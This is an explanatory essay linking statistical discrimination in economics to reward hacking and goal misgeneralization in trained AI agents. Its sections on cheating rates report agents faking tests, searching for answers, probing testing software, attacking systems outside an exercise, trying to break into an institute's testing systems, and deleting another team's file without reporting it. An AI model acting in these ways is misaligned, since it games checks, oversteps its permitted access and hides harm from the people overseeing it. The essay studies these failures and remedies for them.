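The proxies in statistical discrimination are usually correlated with the target rather than parts of it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation.

They begin with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, such as how people usually drive. A reward is a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This makes the base policy a minimum standard, since designers whose optimized policy does worse would have been better off keeping the base policy.

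One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward the cars for a high average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. But the optimized cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing and raises the average speed while the drivers stuck on the ramps never finish their commutes. Ordinary drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the data behind the correlation contained hardly any examples of this.

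Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can go. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and we measure each reward in units of its standard deviation σ under that policy, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward is certain to rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward may fall by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation.

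Phelps's shrinkage is a mild case of the same problem. If the new policy only favors high-scoring situations among those that already occurred, and the rewards follow bell curves, the true reward rises by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of the proxy, so it still improves, but by less than the proxy does. The new policy can do harm only if it also differs from the old one in some other way.

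Their remedy is to reduce the proxy reward during training by a penalty for this departure. AI companies already do something similar when they train language models on human feedback. A separate model, trained on people's preferences, rates the answers, and the company penalizes the language model for drifting from its earlier choices of words. The usual penalty, KL divergence, grows slowly when a model does something its earlier version hardly ever did. Suppose a car now spends 10% of its time blocking a ramp. If it used to do so 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.14 and χ² is 0.8. If it used to do so 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8.

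Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its choice of actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, so a penalty on actions may not detect it. Over time, though, it leads to dangerous glucose levels, which a penalty on situations does detect.

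The researchers tested the penalties in five environments. The figures below are true rewards, so higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
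| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | (not tested) |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty always did worse than the base policy, but optimizing it with the χ² penalty did better in all five cases. For the language model, applying the penalty in either of the two possible places is equivalent, so the small improvement comes only from replacing KL divergence with χ².

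These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice. The researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported whichever earned the most true reward, which designers who can see only the proxy could not do. The method also depends on having a decent base policy, and it discourages good departures from that policy along with bad ones. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward did far better than any policy that had to stay close to the base.

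The definition leaves out some behaviour that most people would call cheating. A coding agent that passes half its tests honestly and fakes the rest may still do more useful work than the base policy, and the definition would then not count its behaviour as reward hacking.

### How often do models cheat?

Tests of current AI models usually count cheating directly, regardless of whether the model did better than some base policy. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.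 The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

One of the cases Faisal describes resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Free space was the measured goal, and the other team's work was the attribute missing from it.

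The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it examined on hacking exercises, where a model must find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the testing software for answers. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its figures as lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

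More capable models did not cheat more often in these exercises, and the institute suggests that the details of training matter as well as capability. This counts against the prediction that better optimizers always exploit their measures more. However, a more capable model that cheats just as often may still do more damage or be harder to catch. A configuration error had made one exercise impossible to solve, and a model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

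Another study of hacking exercises, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), ran 22 models on 23 tasks and checked every run individually. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate, as a proxy for hacking skill, overstated it by more than half. Explicit rules and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given them.

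The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable. Gray Swan counts runs in which an agent cheated, while Kouremetis's figure of 37.1% is the share of passes that involved cheating. Cheating is also difficult to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, observes that detection usually depends on human inspectors or other language models, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. This makes the count more dependable, but only for the planted loopholes.

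Cheating rates also depend heavily on what an agent has seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model's low cheating rate when working alone may therefore not predict its rate in a team.

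## How do economists test why a proxy is used?

An employer may reject an applicant from group B because it dislikes the group or because it holds a correct or false belief about the group, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. The reason matters because accurate information could correct a false belief but would not change a dislike. Economists have devised several tests to identify the reason, but most of them establish less than they first seem to.

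Economists can't establish from ordinary wage records that employers treat Black and white workers unequally, let alone why. If Black workers earn less than white workers with the same schooling, employers may have seen something in interviews that is missing from the researcher's data.

### Matched applications

In a correspondence study, researchers answer job advertisements with fictitious applications that differ systematically only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the résumés a distinctively white name and half a distinctively Black one. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback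 rate about as much as eight more years of work experience.

Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but the actors in a pair were never identical, and they knew what the study was about. When names are randomly assigned to résumés, only the name can explain a gap in callbacks. Employers could still infer something besides race from a name, such as a poor background. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check this and found no sign that names more common among children of educated mothers drew more callbacks.

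Both a taste and a belief could produce this gap, so Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for further evidence. Better résumés raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white names but by only 0.51 points for Black names. This pattern fits Becker's theory poorly, because a prejudiced employer loses more by rejecting a stronger applicant. It also fits poorly with the version of Phelps's theory in which the groups have different averages, because Bertrand and Mullainathan would expect good credentials to help applicants more when employers expect less of them. Aigner and Cain's version, in which the same evidence is noisier for one group, does predict the pattern, but many of the credentials, such as a certificate for a particular piece of software, were easy to verify, which weakens that explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that busy employers may stop reading when they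 see a Black name. However, with about 1,200 résumés of each kind, a difference as large as that between 2.29 and 0.51 points could easily arise by chance, so this evidence is too weak to decide between the theories.

A much larger experiment produced the 2.1-point gap mentioned earlier. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, applying for up to 125 jobs at each. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than one or two of them.

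The racial gap was smaller at more profitable companies, as Becker's theory predicts, and larger in sectors where many jobs involve contact with people, which fits prejudice among customers. Neither pattern is conclusive. For example, more profitable companies may also be better at judging applicants, and so need a proxy less. Kline and colleagues say they measure unequal treatment "however motivated", and a correspondence study can't do much more than that.

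### Does the proxy lose weight over time?

Suppose employers pay graduates more only because schooling is evidence of ability. As they see more of a worker's performance, they should rely more on that performance and less on schooling. An employer who simply likes graduates would keep paying them more. Altonji and Pierret (2001) based a test on this idea in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*.

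The test needs a measure of ability that the researcher can see and employers can't. In a simplified version of their model, this hidden measure z is the worker's productivity. Workers with schooling s have an average productivity of βs, and employers know this. (Both s and z are measured from the average worker.) After t years, employers put a weight θ on the worker's record, and the average wage of workers with a given s and z is

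$$\text{wage}_t=(1-\theta_t)\,\beta s+\theta_t\,z$$

This is Phelps's formula, with βs in place of the group average and the record in place of the test score. If productivity has a variance of 100 among workers with the same schooling, and each year's record has a noise variance of 300, θ rises from 0.25 after one year to 0.5 after three and 0.75 after nine. The effect of schooling on wages should therefore shrink as the effect of z grows.

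A researcher who left out z would miss this. Among workers with schooling s, z averages βs, so their average wage is (1 − θ)βs + θβs = βs in every year. Employers rely less and less on schooling, but its measured effect stays the same because it includes the effect of the ability correlated with schooling.

Altonji and Pierret used a survey that followed 2,976 young American men and included their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. When they held the test score's effect on wages constant as workers gained experience, the effect of schooling hardly changed. When they let the test score's effect vary, an extra year of schooling was associated with wages about 8.6% higher for new workers and 6.1% higher after ten years. Over the same period, the effect of a test score one standard deviation higher rose from roughly zero to 7%. That rise is statistically significant, while the fall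 in the effect of schooling just misses the usual threshold. The pattern also appeared when they used the wages of the men's siblings, instead of test scores, as the measure hidden from employers. Estimates using fathers' education pointed the same way but were too imprecise to be strong evidence.

This is fairly good evidence that employers use schooling as a proxy. If employers had a constant taste for graduates, the effect of schooling would not fade, and the usual rival explanation, that able and educated workers get more training, predicts that it would grow. Another possibility is that knowledge from school fades unless workers get training. Altonji and Pierret acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the effects of training from those of employers' learning.

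Altonji and Pierret applied the same reasoning to race. If employers used race as evidence, it should behave like schooling, with a wage gap at the start of men's careers that shrinks as employers learn more about each worker, provided the wage model lets the effect of the test score grow with experience. If employers ignored race, but it was correlated with skills they could observe only later, it should behave like the hidden test score, with a small gap that grows. Among men with the same schooling and test scores, the gap was almost zero for new workers and about 12% after ten years. Altonji and Pierret conclude that statistical discrimination plays a relatively minor part in the racial wage gap.

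That conclusion is much less secure than the one about schooling. The estimate for new workers is so imprecise that the true gap could be 12% in either direction. The later widening could also come from unequal access to training, or from discrimination that gets worse in senior jobs. The test also covers only wages, so it misses discrimination by employers that never call a Black applicant back, like many in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study.

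The model also assumes that every employer can see a worker's record, but the current employer may learn much more than its competitors do. *Three Essays on Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2013), a dissertation based on the same survey, allows for this and finds that employers did use race as evidence when hiring high school graduates.

### Comparing results across groups

An outcome test looks at how decisions turned out. Knowles, Persico and Todd used one in 2001 to study police in Maryland, who searched Black drivers' cars much more often than white drivers'. If the police only wanted to find drugs, they would search the drivers who seemed most likely to carry them. If they were prejudiced, they would also search Black drivers who seemed unlikely to have any, so searches of Black drivers would succeed less often. The success rates were similar, so the researchers concluded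 that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers.

The outcome test has a weakness: prejudice affects borderline cases, while success rates are averages over everyone the police search. Suppose half the drivers in one group have a 10% chance of carrying drugs and the other half have a 90% chance. In a second group, half have a 10% chance and half have a 60% chance. The police search everyone whose chance is at least 50%, regardless of group. Searches then succeed 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. The test would suggest prejudice against the second group, although the police held everyone to the same standard.

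Average success rates can also hide prejudice. Suppose people in a third group have either a 30% or a 90% chance of carrying drugs, and the police search everyone in it. Their success rate is 60%, the same as in the second group. But in either of the other groups, they would not have searched people with a 30% chance.

Knowles, Persico and Todd addressed this problem with a model in which drivers know how likely the police are to search them. Drivers with a 90% chance of carrying drugs would attract constant searches, and many would stop carrying. This continues until every kind of driver that the police search is equally likely to have drugs, so the average case is also the borderline case. The argument is sound if drivers are well informed and react strongly, but it doesn't justify outcome tests where people don't respond to how others judge them.

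### Looking only at borderline cases

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang measured borderline cases directly in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018). Judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and some are stricter than others. If courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The borderline cases are the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release.

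Here is an invented example, with 100 defendants from each group for each judge.

| | Strict judge: released | Later rearrested | Lenient judge: released | Later rearrested | Rearrest rate of the extra ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 6 | 70 | 9 | 30% |
| Group B | 50 | 5 | 60 | 6 | 10% |

For the strict judge, the average rearrest rate is 10% in both groups, so an ordinary outcome test would show no difference. But the ten extra defendants released by the lenient judge had a rearrest rate of 30% in group A and only 10% in group B. Defendants from group B had to be much safer to have a chance of release. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found this kind of difference in real courts, where it disadvantaged Black defendants.

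The calculation assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released. It also assumes that judges care only about the outcome the researcher measures, and Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy argued in 2020 that the test can fail when they don't. Suppose all judges accept a 30% risk of rearrest if the charge is minor but only 10% if it is serious, whatever the defendant's group. If the borderline defendants in group A faced minor charges and those in group B faced serious ones, the numbers would be the same as in the table. Researchers can compare defendants with similar charges, but they can't match defendants on considerations that don't appear in court records.

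Even if the test works perfectly, a gap between borderline cases could mean either that judges dislike Black defendants or that they sincerely overestimate the risk of releasing them. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang thought that false stereotypes could explain their results.

### Different motives, same behaviour

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show that this ambiguity affects most of the tests above. Their argument is easy to follow with the earlier hiring example. An employer with a weight w on the test score hires applicants from a group if their estimated productivity reaches a bar u. If the employer believes that the group averages m, the lowest score it accepts is

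$$y=m+\frac{u-m}{w}$$

In that example, w was 0.5, and the employer hired from group A at a score of 100 and from group B at 110. Solving for group B gives u = (110 + m)/2. This equation has infinitely many solutions, each a different mixture of belief and preference. Bohren and colleagues call the set of solutions an isodiscrimination curve. A correspondence study can at best identify which curve an employer is on.

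These three employers are all on the same curve. Each believes that group A averages 100 and sets a bar of 100 for it.

| Employer | Believed average of group B | Bar for group B | Score needed from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on beliefs only | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Prejudiced against B | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Thinks badly of B but wants to hire from it | 80 | 95 | 110 |

Suppose a researcher learns that group B's true average is 100. Group B applicants who score 110 then have an expected productivity of 105, compared with 100 for the borderline applicants from A. A researcher who assumes that employers' beliefs are correct will conclude that both employers are prejudiced, but the first is only wrong about the group.

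If the true average is 90, the borderline applicants from both groups have an expected productivity of 100, and the same researcher will find no prejudice. This time the researcher will wrongly clear the second employer, which doesn't know that the groups differ but demands more from group B anyway. The researcher will also clear the third employer, whose false belief and lower bar for group B happen to cancel out. If this employer favors group B only when hiring, the false belief will hurt its group B workers later, when they apply for promotion.

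Outcome data can therefore rule out only one explanation, that the employer has correct beliefs and no preference between the groups. They can do so only when outcomes for borderline cases differ between the groups. Bohren and colleagues add that researchers who assume beliefs are correct will attribute the effects of false beliefs to preferences.

Economists have routinely assumed that the beliefs behind statistical discrimination are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination, published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 tested whether it came from tastes or beliefs. Only seven tested whether the beliefs were false.

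### Giving employers more evidence

A researcher can learn more by varying how much direct evidence employers receive. If an employer sees the average of three independent tests instead of one score, the noise variance falls from 100 to about 33 and w rises to 0.75. All three employers still require a score of 100 from group A applicants, but the scores they require from group B applicants now differ.

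| Employer | One test | Three tests | Very many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on beliefs only | 110 | 103.3 | 100 |
| Prejudiced against B | 110 | 106.7 | 105 |
| Thinks badly of B but wants to hire from it | 110 | 100 | 95 |

When an evaluator has enough evidence about each applicant, beliefs about the group no longer affect the decision, and only the bar the applicant must clear still matters. Bohren and colleagues prove that comparing decisions made with two different amounts of evidence is enough to calculate that bar. This suggests testing a trained agent by giving it clearer views of the doors.

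This method can't show whether the beliefs are true, or whether they concern the group's average or the reliability of its scores. The extra evidence must also be of the same kind as the evidence the employer already has. Adding a college entrance score to a school record doesn't work, because an employer may think school records are more informative for one group and entrance scores for the other.

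### Asking employers what they believe

Bohren and colleagues tried a more direct approach in an online experiment. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India to act as workers and answer 50 multiple-choice math questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which listed age, gender and country along with details such as favorite color, and offered each worker a wage.

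The researchers then picked one of the profiles and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was higher than the price, the employer hired the worker at that price and received 1 cent for every correct answer. An employer who cares only about average earnings should therefore offer 1 cent for each correct answer they expect from the worker. This puts the offers, the scores and the employers' beliefs on the same scale.

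After the 20 offers, the researchers asked the employers how well they thought each group had done on average.

| | Gap in offers | Gap in true scores | Gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 |
| Younger minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

An outcome test would use only the first two columns. Employers offered Americans about 2 cents less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well (the small difference in scores was not statistically significant). A researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were correct would conclude that employers were prejudiced against Americans, and also against men, whose offers were only 1.05 cents higher than women's although their scores were 3.32 points higher.

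The third column shows why the first conclusion was wrong. Employers believed that Indians scored 2.72 points higher, which more than accounts for the higher offers. If anything, they offered Indians 0.58 cents less than their beliefs justified. They also underestimated the difference between men and women. Taking their beliefs into account reduces the apparent prejudice against men from 2.27 to 0.84 cents.

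The remaining differences may not be prejudice either. In all three comparisons, the gap in offers was in the same direction as the gap in beliefs but smaller. Cautious employers who acted on only part of what they believed would produce this pattern without preferring either group. Bohren and colleagues also point out that employers who pay two groups more equally than the groups' results justify may be acting on a sense of fairness, which economists would still classify as a taste.

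Employers may misreport their beliefs, or change them to justify offers they have already made. Half the employers were promised a large reward for accurate answers, and they gave nearly the same answers as the rest. This makes deliberate misreporting unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that employers had come to believe their own excuses.

The experiment also casts doubt on another common test, which compares decision-makers from different groups. For example, if Black and white police officers treat the same drivers differently, a researcher might infer that some of the officers are prejudiced, on the assumption that they all hold the same, correct beliefs about the drivers. But the American and Indian employers in the experiment held significantly different beliefs about the two nationalities.

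### Correcting the beliefs

Next, the researchers told the employers the true average score of each group and asked for offers on ten more profiles. Employers who had merely been misinformed should change their offers, while those whose beliefs were a cover for dislike should not.

The extra amount offered to Indian workers fell from 2.14 cents to 1.07. When the researchers held the workers' other traits constant and compared employers' later offers with their own earlier ones, it fell from 2.02 cents to 0.37. Depending on the method, information therefore removed between half and four fifths of the gap. Bohren and colleagues conclude that most of the original discrimination came from false beliefs. That is reasonable for nationality, but the cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Some employers may have distrusted the new figures, but the researchers did not ask about beliefs again. Others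 may have changed their offers because they guessed what the study was about.

Correcting false beliefs can increase discrimination, as it did for gender. Employers had underestimated the difference between men's and women's average scores. Once they learned the averages, they offered men about 1.7 cents more than women, up from 1.05 cents.

Outside the laboratory, employers who avoid a group may never get such a correction, and to provide one, researchers need an unbiased measure of the target. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to record a speed below the true one when the driver is white. They also cite a study of minority baseball pitchers, who expected umpires to discriminate against them and changed how they pitched, so their results understated their ability.

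None of these tests shows why an accurate belief is accurate. In Coate and Loury's model, employers' beliefs about a group are true only because the employers' own expectations make them true. An outcome test would classify these employers as accurate and unprejudiced, and telling them the true averages would change nothing. Lang and Lehmann judge that models of this kind have "little empirical content" so far.

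| Test | Data needed | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence study | Replies to matched applications | Equal treatment |
| Employer learning | Wages over several years and a measure of ability that employers can't see | A constant taste as the only reason, if training doesn't explain the change |
| Outcome test on averages | Results for the people selected from each group | Very little, unless the average case is also the borderline case |
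| Test at the margin | Results, and near-random assignment to strict and lenient decision-makers | Correct beliefs without prejudice, if nothing unmeasured affects the decision |
| More direct evidence | Decisions based on different amounts of the same kind of evidence | A preference, if the gap disappears as evidence accumulates |
| Asking about beliefs | Decisions, stated beliefs and true results | Any one of the three reasons, if people report their beliefs honestly |
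| Revealing true averages | Decisions before and after | Taste as the only reason, if decisions change |

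## Does a trained model infer from a proxy or pursue it?

Economists can tell whether an employer discriminates because of beliefs about a group or a distaste for it by giving the employer more direct evidence about each applicant, because only the beliefs then lose their influence on hiring. The equivalent test for a trained agent is to let it observe the target directly and see whether it still follows the proxy.

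### Agents that ignore a visible target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. They used simple video games with automatically generated levels and changed one thing between training and testing.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere | Ran to the far right |
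| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin and must avoid enemies and obstacles on the way. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was moved after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This held across ten training runs with different random starting points.

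An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so its success rate can mislead. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained the cheese-maze agent with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent that used the corner only as evidence of where the cheese was would have no reason to do this, because it could see the cheese.

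The maze with the line has no right answer, because training never established whether the goal was a line or something yellow. The 89% figure comes from 102 runs, excluding those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

The keys-and-chests experiment is the best evidence here of a model pursuing a proxy. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one helped the agent earn more reward. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. An agent that collected keys only to open chests should have stopped once it had enough, since it could see how many chests were left. But an agent that couldn't compare its number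 of keys with the number of remaining chests might behave the same way.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

The CoinRun agent ignored a coin in plain view, so by the economists' test it seems to pursue the right-hand end of the level. But it might instead be seeking reward and falsely believe that the reward depends on reaching that end. The coin was at the far right in every training level, so nothing in training could have shown the agent that the reward depended on the coin rather than the place.

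The agent might also fail to read the direct signal. It never needed to detect a coin anywhere except beside the wall, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it might not recognize one elsewhere.

Two further tests could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | If the coin is much easier to see | If the agent learns that coins pay anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues the right-hand end | Still runs right | Still runs right |
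| It seeks reward and believes the reward is at the right-hand end | Still runs right | Goes to the coin |
| It seeks the coin but doesn't recognize it | Goes to the coin | Still runs right |

Giving the agent a clearer view of the target therefore can't tell us whether it has a different goal or a false belief about what the target is. The other test needs an agent that can learn a fact without changing its parameters. The CoinRun agents had no memory, so they could learn that coins earn a reward anywhere in a level only through more training, which might also change their goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. This shows how to train an agent that seeks coins, but not why the original agent ignored them.

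One part of the system, the "critic", comes close to a measurable belief. It predicts how much reward is still to come, and the training method used its predictions to adjust the "actor", which chooses the moves. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall, so an agent acting on it should have stopped there, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases.

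The actor's behaviour therefore did not follow from the critic's predictions. This is only weak evidence against the false-belief explanation, because the actor doesn't use the critic when choosing its moves. Langosco and colleagues also don't claim to have found a goal inside the network. In their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and a goal-directed explanation predicts its behaviour better than a fixed routine does.

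### Can an agent have consistent preferences?

If agents pursue features such as shape or color, their choices should be consistent in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. Some agents learned only one goal, and others learned a second afterwards. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

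The researchers gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent's choice between two objects depended only on the difference in their scores. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The training did not require this consistency, so it makes sense to describe the agents as having preferences.

Shape tended to matter more than color in these mazes, but color mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem. The feature an agent comes to prefer evidently depends on details of the training and the images.

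Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after learning the second. This could reflect either a taste or a false belief. A belief should change when the rewards change, but in these experiments the second round of training contained only the new goal object. The agents never saw that the old one no longer earned a reward, so a false belief could have survived, as in a learning trap.

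### Two identical features

The training data cannot settle how much a model should rely on each of two features that always coincide. Suppose a model predicts a quantity x from two inputs. One is the target feature, which equals x. The other is a proxy that carries exactly the same information on a larger scale, so that it equals 3x. The model's prediction is

$$\hat{x}=a\cdot x+b\cdot(3x)$$

The model is perfectly accurate in training whenever a + 3b = 1. It could put all its weight on the target (a = 1, b = 0), all on the proxy (a = 0, b = ⅓), or use any mixture of the two that satisfies the equation.

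Now suppose that training minimizes a² + b², which favors small weights. The best solution has b three times as large as a, because each unit of weight on the proxy contributes three times as much to the prediction. This gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The target then contributes 0.1x to the prediction and the proxy contributes 0.9x, or 90%.

Training can produce small weights even if the designers don't ask for them. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) relies on earlier work showing that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps, leads to the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. It also gives an example in which a linear model achieves smaller weights by using a spurious feature. In the earlier example with weights a and b, if both start at zero, every step changes b three times as much as a, so training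 arrives at the same 90%.

If the two features later differ, the model will respond nine times as strongly to the proxy as to the target, even though no training example favored the proxy. If the designers had divided the proxy by three before training, the model would have responded equally to both. Phelps's employer would not make this mistake, because its estimate doesn't depend on the units of the test score. The proxy's 90% share is only a weight in a formula, so we can't use it to tell whether the model infers from the proxy or pursues it.

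Real features rarely coincide perfectly, but their scale can still matter. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on two correlated features. One predicted the answer correctly 90% of the time, while the other did so 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were relatively unbiased, because here the data favored one split over the others. In images, a network similarly relied more on the larger of two shapes even when the smaller one was more informative.

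A few examples in which the features disagree may not be enough to correct this. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyze linear networks trained on clusters of similar examples. If the centers of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight associated with a cluster is

$$w=\frac{\pi m}{v+\pi m^2}$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With m and v both equal to 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. If v is only 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. Rare examples therefore have much less influence when the examples within each cluster vary a lot.

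### Training on the cases of greatest regret

Training also gives a model little reward for distinguishing the target from the proxy when the two rarely differ. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points per maze, so learning to find the cheese wherever it is would add only 0.01 points.

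*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the target, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C points short of the best possible score on the target. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, with the rest non-distinguishing. Training never finds the best policy exactly, so the paper assumes only that it gets within ε points of the best average score.

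Their first theorem is that if scores run from 0 to 1 and α is no larger than ε, some policy that training could accept pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment but falls more than βC points short on the target. In the cheese example, this applies whenever training can be off by 0.01 points or more. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not that it will happen, because it doesn't model which acceptable policies a network tends to learn.

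Their remedy, minimax regret training, changes which levels the agent practises on. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's expected score. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent learns to reduce it. The corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so learning to find it is now worth 1 point instead of 0.01.

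The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best on this measure will also score within ε of the best possible after deployment, however rare the distinguishing levels were. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the best policy has zero regret on all of them. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

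This guarantee has several conditions:

- The adversary must be able to find or create distinguishing levels, and the agent must be able to train on them.
- The reward in those levels must be correct, so the method doesn't help with a faulty reward.
- The levels met after deployment must belong to the range that the adversary could choose from.
- If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the least regret that any single policy must accept.

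The designers don't need to know what the proxy is. The adversary looks for high regret instead of low scores because one that looked for low scores could keep choosing unsolvable mazes, from which the agent would learn nothing about cheese.

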